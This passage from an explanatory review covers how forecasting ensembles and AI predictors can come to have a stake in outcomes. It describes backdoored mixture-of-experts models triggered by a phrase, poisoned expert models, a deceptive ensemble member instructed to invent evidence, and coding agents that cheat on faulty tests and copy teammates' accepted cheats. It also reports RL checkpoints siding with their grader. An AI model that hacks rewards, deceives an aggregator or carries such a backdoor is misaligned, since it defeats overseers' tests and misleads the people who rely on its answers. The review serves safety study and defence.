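where the growth factor is the number by which an update multiplies an answer's probability before rescaling. Suppose 10% of a model's answers flatter the grader, and an update multiplies their probability by 1.2 and leaves the others alone. The covariance is 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.018 and the average factor is 1.02, so flattery rises by 1.8 percentage points to 11.8%.

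Under this equation, a trait can spread without causing the reward. In a toy simulation in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, the reward depended only on the quality of each action. A trait spread if it usually accompanied good actions and declined if it accompanied bad ones. A trait that no action displayed could not spread or decline. A Bayesian mixture follows the same equation, and each component's growth factor is the probability it gave to the outcome. A component's hidden aim can therefore spread along with its accurate forecasts.

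Training on many different tasks may favour a general interest in reward. *Physics of RL* supports this hypothesis with a toy model, and a simpler calculation shows why it might be true. Suppose each round of training doubles the weight of every kind of reasoning that would have scored well in it. Suppose also that a habit suited to only one task starts with a million times the weight of reasoning about what the grader rewards. After 40 rounds on the same task, both weights have doubled 40 times and the habit keeps its advantage. If four tasks get ten rounds each instead, each task's habit doubles only ten times, while reasoning about the grader still doubles 40 times and ends with about 1,000 times the weight of any habit.

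Evidence from real models is mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined four versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. The researchers taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and that somebody else, such as its users, wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. In December 2026 vigji, in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to repeat the test on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. The two models differ in too many ways to tell which difference matters, but the Olmo result shows that reinforcement learning doesn't always have a detectable effect of this kind.

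Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that an interest in reward is only one of several simple motivations that selection could favour about equally. It also says this outcome is far from certain, partly because of inoculation prompting, in which developers ask for an unwanted behaviour during training so that the model is less likely to adopt it when nobody asks. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* says that current AI systems routinely try to score well in ways their users didn't intend, such as writing the expected test results into a program or playing down problems.

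These findings concern a stake in the grader's verdict. That stake becomes a stake in events when the verdict depends on something the model can influence, as it would if developers rewarded forecasts according to what happened after people read them.

### Systems that pay their parts

The parts of an ordinary neural network are only loosely comparable to traders, because no part receives a reward of its own. Some older designs reward their parts explicitly. The computer scientist John Holland described one in *Properties of the Bucket Brigade* (1985). It has many rules, each with a number called its strength. Rules that fit the current situation bid a fraction of their strength for the right to act. A winner gives the amount it bid to the rules that acted just before it and created the situation. When a reward arrives, the rules active at that moment receive it.

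Suppose three rules act in sequence, each bids a tenth of its strength, and the last one receives a reward of 50. Its strength grows until it reaches 500, where its bid is also 50. The second rule receives that bid, so its strength approaches 500 too, followed by the first rule's. In this way a reward reaches rules that acted long before it arrived. A rule gives up its bid each time it acts, so it can't keep its strength by bidding high and achieving nothing. But when several rules act at once, one that contributes nothing may still share what the others earned.

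Eric Baum (1999), in *Toward a Model of Intelligence as an Economy of Agents*, dealt with this by giving the world one owner at a time. Small programs called agents bid for it. The highest bidder pays the current owner, acts, keeps any reward that arrives, and then sells the world to the next bidder. Agents that run out of money disappear, and rich ones finance new agents. Baum insisted on two rules:

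- Property: only the owner may act, and an agent can't take the world without paying its owner.
- Conservation of money: whatever one agent pays, another receives, so new money enters only as reward from outside.

The property rule discourages agents from damaging the world, because an agent that buys it for 30 and damages it will have to sell it for less. Conservation stops a ring of agents from getting rich by trading with one another. Baum and Igor Durdanovic reported in *Evolution of Cooperative Problem Solving in an Artificial Economy* (2000) that such an economy, starting from random programs, learned to solve almost all of its block-stacking puzzles with stacks 200 blocks high, while competing methods managed stacks of at most eight.

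Neither rule changes what the outside world rewards. If it rewards accurate forecasts and agents can affect the events being forecast, an agent that makes an event more predictable increases the reward and, under Baum's rules, can sell the world for more. The software company's accuracy payment rewarded the engineer for a delay in the same way.

Baum's agents pay what they bid, so an agent that knows its turn is worth 40 would rather bid 26 if its rival bids 25. *Decentralized Reinforcement Learning* (Michael Chang and colleagues, 2020) instead uses a second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. An agent's bid then affects whether it wins but not what it pays, so its best bid is what the turn is worth to it. However, the previous owner now receives 25 for a situation worth 40, so it has too little reason to create that situation. The paper's solution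 is to give every agent a copy. Both copies bid 40, so the winner pays 40 and the previous owner receives the full value. Chang and colleagues proved that bidding this way is an equilibrium and leads the system to the best sequence of actions. Under this payment rule, an agent can't gain by misstating a value on its own, but two copies that both bid low could keep the difference.

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) uses an auction to define rational choice for an agent with limited computing power. Each hypothesis recommends an action and promises a reward. The agent follows the highest promise that a hypothesis can afford, charges that hypothesis the promised amount, and pays it the reward that the action brings. A hypothesis can't exaggerate for long under these rules. If it promises 0.9 and delivers 0.5, it loses 0.4 each time and soon can't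 afford to bid.

The agent must also keep testing hypotheses that have had bad luck, so it gives each of them a small allowance that never stops. A hostile hypothesis also receives this allowance and can save it. If an honest rival promises 0.8, the hostile one can promise slightly more, choose an action that brings only 0.1, and reduce its savings by about 0.7. The allowances shrink towards zero on average, so such choices become rare, but the theory does not limit the harm from any one of them.

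### Traders inside a logical inductor

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) builds a predictor out of a simulated market. The predictor, called a logical inductor, gives probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The traders are computer programs that together cover every trading strategy that runs reasonably fast. Each contract pays $1 if its statement is true, and its price is the predictor's probability for that statement. The algorithm sets the prices so that no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. A trader that could consistently beat the prices would make such profits, so the prices must eventually reflect any pattern that a fast program can find.

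The guarantee is about prices, and a principal who uses them to choose an action can still be manipulated. Suppose the software company uses such a market to decide whether to hire contractors. As before, the true chance of shipping on time is 0.5 with them and 0.25 without. While everyone expects the company to hire them, a trader buys 100 contracts on "late" at 50 cents, then bets against the contractors until the forecast chance of shipping on time if they are hired falls below 0.25. The company decides not to hire them, the chance of a delay rises to 0.75, and the trader's contracts gain $25 in expected value. The bets against the contractors cost the trader nothing, because those bets count only if the contractors are hired.

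Traders who know the truth can bet the other way, but they earn nothing unless they spend enough to change the decision. If the trader did this repeatedly, the price of "late" would come to reflect it and the profits would stop. The company would then have an accurate forecast of a bad decision. The company could expose the false conditional forecast by occasionally choosing an action at random, with the drawback described earlier.

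Another possible fix is to replace the contracts on the event with Hudson's zero-sum score. The trader above would then have no position that gains from a delay, and a rival could profit by correcting the false forecast. But Hudson's proof assumes that the forecasters have the same information. The traders in a logical inductor differ greatly in what they can compute, so the better-informed ones could still gain by influencing the company.

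### Training a predictor to have no stake

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) proposes removing the stake instead of regulating it. It describes a "Scientist AI" in which one part generates theories to explain the data and another uses those theories to answer questions with probabilities. The system takes a person's statement as evidence that the person said it, without assuming it is true, so that it doesn't learn to repeat what people like to hear. Training rewards the system for matching the correct Bayesian answer and never for the effects of giving it.

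The comparison of training methods supports this part of the design. Krueger and colleagues tested learners whose predictions could affect later data. Those trained by ordinary gradient descent passed, but learners often failed once the researchers added selection. The later versions of o3 that sided with their grader had also had more of the reinforcement learning that the proposal avoids. But a predictor can influence events even if it isn't rewarded for doing so. Kosoy's predictor had no stake in either outcome, yet it drifted to one of them after it was retrained on events it had affected. Developers of a Scientist AI would have to exclude such data, or ask it only to forecast what would happen if nobody read the forecast.

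A second difficulty is that training only approximates the Bayesian answer. A network could match that answer on all the training data and still contain something like a malign hypothesis. The later safety theorem for a disinterested predictor bounds the probability of this, but the bound depends on two quantities that nobody can yet compute.

Users can also turn a predictor into an agent. If they repeatedly ask which action is most likely to achieve a goal and carry out the answer, the combined system pursues the goal, even though the predictor has no preference about it. Bengio and colleagues recognise this risk, and they propose using the predictor as a guardrail on other AI systems, among other uses. Gwern Branwen argued in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that systems that act and choose which data to collect will outperform systems that only answer questions. If so, developers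 will face commercial pressure to add the kind of training that the proposal leaves out.

A company might also give predictors a stake without noticing. Suppose it trains ten predictors on fixed data, releases them to different customers, and keeps the one with the best record. No training update rewarded any of them for influencing events, but selecting by record does. Choosing one of ten is weak selection, carrying at most about 3.3 bits of information. A company that repeats this with every new version, copying the winner each time, is running a slow form of population-based training.

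## Language-model ensembles with a compromised member

In most experiments on compromised members, researchers make a member misbehave through training or instructions, rather than waiting for one to acquire a stake, and measure the damage to the combined answer. The results show how much harm a hostile member could do, but not how likely a model is to become hostile.

### One bad expert inside a network

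A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. In a mixture of experts, many layers contain several subnetworks, called experts, and a router. For each token, the router gives every expert a score, keeps the highest few and converts their scores into weights. With two experts, the layer's output is

first weight × first expert's output + second weight × second expert's output.

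Suppose the router gives four experts scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and keeps the top two. In a common design, their weights are e²/(e² + e) = 0.73 and e/(e² + e) = 0.27. The model doesn't run the other two on this token, which saves computing power. The router chooses again for the next token, and each layer has its own router.

A Bayesian mixture weights each component by its past accuracy, whereas a router weights each expert using only the current input. An expert can therefore have almost no weight on a thousand ordinary inputs and a large weight on the next one. The hostile component in the earlier example had to forecast well for 100 rounds to keep its weight, but a hostile expert needs only an input that the router sends to it.

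*BadMoE* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much a compromised expert could do in three open models. The experts had no stake in the outcome, but the researchers retrained two of them in one layer, along with some of the model's shared parts, so that a short trigger phrase produced a chosen response, such as an insult.

| Model | Altered experts' share of the layer's output | Triggered inputs that produced the chosen response | After disabling the altered experts |
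|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 27% | 196 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| OLMoE | 4% | 198 of 200 | 0 of 200 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 3% | 199 of 200 | 0 of 200 |

Two experts that supplied 3% of one layer's output could therefore determine nearly every answer. The shares are averages over all the tokens in a prompt, so they may understate the experts' influence on the trigger phrase. Disabling two other experts instead made almost no difference. Sending ordinary inputs to the altered experts didn't produce the chosen response, so the attack needed both the experts and the phrase.

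Ordinary testing would probably miss this. On 2,464 inputs without the phrase, two of the models never produced the insult and the third produced it once. Performance on normal tasks stayed about the same. After each of six general defences, including filtering unusual words and retraining on clean data, the phrase still worked more than 80% of the time in Mixtral.

Defences designed for mixtures of experts did better. Removing experts that the model seldom used for ordinary inputs stopped the attack, but the quality of Mixtral's answers fell from 5.9 to 3.3 on a ten-point scale. Redirecting inputs away from such experts reduced the attack's success to 18% in Mixtral and 0.5% in OLMoE, with a smaller loss of quality. A developer with a trusted copy of the original model can restore the altered experts. Comparing the two copies located both altered experts in Mixtral but couldn't reliably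 distinguish a malicious change from harmless retraining.

Some developers build a mixture from models that other people have trained. Kim, Na and colleagues (2025), in *MOEVIL*, combined four such models after training one, a mathematics specialist, to comply with harmful requests. They tried three ways of poisoning it. Used alone, the specialist gave harmful answers to about 96% of test requests under every method. The mixture gave harmful answers to 0.8%, 52% or 79% of requests, depending on the method, compared with 0.6% when all four models were safe.

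The highest figure came from a method designed to attract the router. The damage an expert does in a mixture depends partly on how often the router chooses it, so its behaviour on its own is a poor guide to that damage. Adding two more safe experts reduced the 79% to 55%. The mixture did about as well on mathematics, programming and other tasks as it did without the attack, so benchmark scores did not reveal the attack.

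Further safety training of the routers alone largely corrected the effect of one poisoned expert, but helped little when there were several. Also retraining some expert layers greatly reduced the harm from two or three poisoned experts, but required training 3,512 times as many parameters. Unpoisoned experts also affect safety. *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation* (2026) reports that switching selected experts on or off reduced safety by 41%.

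### One deceptive model among seven

Language models in an ensemble often exchange text instead of numbers. One model reads what the others wrote and judges how much to rely on it, so no formula limits a member's influence.

*This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) studies a mixture of seven models. Three models answer a question, three more read those answers and write their own, and an aggregator writes the final answer from the second set. The researchers instructed one model in the second group to deceive the aggregator, so its dishonesty came from the instruction, not from a stake in the outcome.

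Their first test, AlpacaEval 2.0, has 805 questions. An AI judge compares each answer with one from an older GPT-4 model and adjusts for length. Llama 3.1 70B won 38.1% of these comparisons on its own and 49.2% as the aggregator of an honest ensemble. The researchers then told one member to argue for the opposite conclusion and allowed it to invent evidence. The win rate fell to 37.9%, which eliminated the ensemble's benefit. A larger aggregator did not reduce the loss, and a more capable deceiver generally increased it.

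The second test, QuALITY, asks multiple-choice questions about long passages. The aggregator couldn't see the passage, so it had to rely on the other members. In the most damaging version, each of them saw only part of it. The researchers gave the honest members the correct answer to support, and told the deceptive one to support a wrong answer and attack the correct one. With Mixtral as the aggregator, accuracy was 38% without help, 93% when all the other members were honest, and 44% when one of them was deceptive.

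Most of this loss came from the deception, not from missing information. Removing the deceiver's text raised accuracy by 45 percentage points, even though it also removed that member's part of the passage.

The damage was smaller when every member could read the whole passage. With Llama 3.1 70B as the aggregator, one deceiver reduced accuracy from 97% to 88%. A member that was given the wrong answer and argued for it, without attacking the correct one, reduced accuracy by only one point. An ensemble that is robust to honest mistakes may therefore still be vulnerable to deliberate deception.

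The paper's title refers to the Doge of Venice, whom the republic elected through alternating votes and lotteries to limit the power of any one family. Wolf and colleagues adapted this idea into four defences. They tested all four on the passages and used AlpacaEval to test the two that don't need multiple-choice answers.

| Defence | Accuracy on passages | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No deceiver and no defence | 93% | 49.2% |
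| One deceiver and no defence | 44% | 37.9% |
| Answer from different subsets of the texts, then vote | 61% | – |
| Answer from different subsets, then discard the smaller cluster of answers | 80% | 50.1% |
| Tell the aggregator which texts resemble each other | 55% | – |
| Discard the smaller cluster of texts | 82% | 50.2% |

Voting helped only partly, perhaps because the deceiver's text appears in most of the possible selections. There are seven ways to choose at least one of the aggregator's three texts, and four of them include the deceiver's. The honest answer therefore wins the vote only if the aggregator sometimes resists the deception.

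Clustering resembles trimming outliers from a set of numbers. A separate model converts each text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and an algorithm divides the texts into two groups by similarity. The method then discards the smaller group, which is always a single text when there are three. This removes the deceiver's text if the two honest texts resemble each other more than either resembles the deceiver's. If two members told the same lie, clustering would probably discard the honest text. Wolf and colleagues tested the defences only against a single deceiver, and the models they used are now far behind the best available.

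### Cheating that spreads through a team

Trimmed means and consensus rules assume a limit on the number of dishonest members. That limit may not hold when members can see and copy one another's work.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied reward hacking in AI agents that write programs. Reward hacking means passing a check by exploiting its flaws instead of doing the task properly. Each problem included a faulty test that every correct program would fail. An agent could submit a correct program and fail the test, report the fault, or cheat by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected. The instructions forbade cheating.

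7% of agents cheated when working alone. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of earlier submissions, each marked as accepted or rejected. In the first round, when this record was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced much of the increase to one sentence telling agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. In later rounds, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. If one member of a team of 16 cheated and 94% of the others copied it, about 15 of the 16 would be cheating in the next round.

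In other experiments, Vaid planted the record and varied how many accepted cheats it contained. The table shows the percentage of agents that cheated.

| Model | No accepted cheats | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases and never copied the cheat. This doesn't establish a general difference between developers, because Vaid cites another 2026 study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5.

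Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, but in the original teams the cheating began without a planted example or an instruction to cheat. Those agents behaved as if they preferred an accepted submission to an honest one, which would be a stake in the grader's verdict. But agents could also learn from the record how to pass a test that no correct program could pass, so some may have only copied a method that worked. The experiments don't show that agents cared about anything beyond the task.

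In one experiment, catching a cheat did not stop other agents from copying it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated too. A principal who keeps a dishonest answer out of the final result may therefore still need to hide it from the other members. Vaid hasn't tested whether removing rejected cheats from the record would stop agents from copying them.

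Warnings helped most when they arrived early. After an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the record didn't show whether the system had accepted the earlier cheat, compared with 82% if the record showed that it had. Vaid recommends accepting code only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure that warnings reach the team before the code is accepted.

Cheating carried over to new problems, but much less when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes. Within one conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat also cheated on a second problem with an empty record, compared with 32% of those that had not. With a fresh agent, the figures were 39% and 32%.

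Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and 64 planted agents stayed honest. On the first problem, the share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when the honest agents stayed silent, but reached only 12% when they posted warnings. On the second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread of cheating depended heavily on the task. All the tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and forecasting gives agents fewer obvious ways to cheat.

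### Teams of AI forecasters

AI forecasting ensembles are now about as accurate as teams of very good human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, compared ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, down from 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. If the teams were equally good, chance would produce a gap of at least 0.26 points more than nine times in ten. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reached a similar conclusion using another benchmark.

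The choice of members mattered a great deal. A team of all 274 bots trailed the professionals by 12.08 points, so including the weaker bots hurt accuracy much more than it helped. The tournament measured accuracy but did not test how well a team resists a dishonest member. In the spring, the bots' developers competed for $50,000, so they had a stake in their scores, but they could do little to affect the outcomes being forecast, such as how many cars Tesla would deliver.

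A language-model ensemble can also fail because its members make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. They did so substantially more often when they shared a developer or basic design, and when each was more accurate. Shared training data is one possible explanation, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect.

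Suppose every forecaster's error has the same variance, and c is the correlation between any two errors. Averaging n forecasts gives an error variance of

(one forecaster's variance) × (c + (1 − c)/n).

Averaging ten independent forecasts reduces the variance to 10% of a single forecast's. If each pair of forecasts has a correlation of 0.5, the variance falls only to 55%, and adding 90 more forecasts reduces it to 50.5%.

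An aggregation rule that tolerates one bad member in ten gives no protection if all ten run on the same compromised model. Many forecasting bots probably share models. Reporting on a survey of 39 bot developers, Metaculus described a tournament in which "everyone is using frontier models", and only a few companies make those.

Bots may also share errors because they read the same market prices. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* (2026) argues that an AI forecaster anchored to market prices will move whenever the market does. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has a stake in this argument. But the concern fits Rasooly and Rozzi's finding that more than half the effect of their random trades on prices remained after 60 days. If many bots relied on a manipulated price, their agreement would look like independent confirmation of it.

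There is less evidence that AI forecasts already change the events they describe. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) publishes AI forecasts alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community, so the public can read and react to them.

To test whether publishing a forecast affects how likely an event is, a publisher could make AI forecasts for many similar questions and release a random half of them. If events given an 80% chance happened more often when people could read the forecast than when they couldn't, publishing the forecasts would be helping to cause them.
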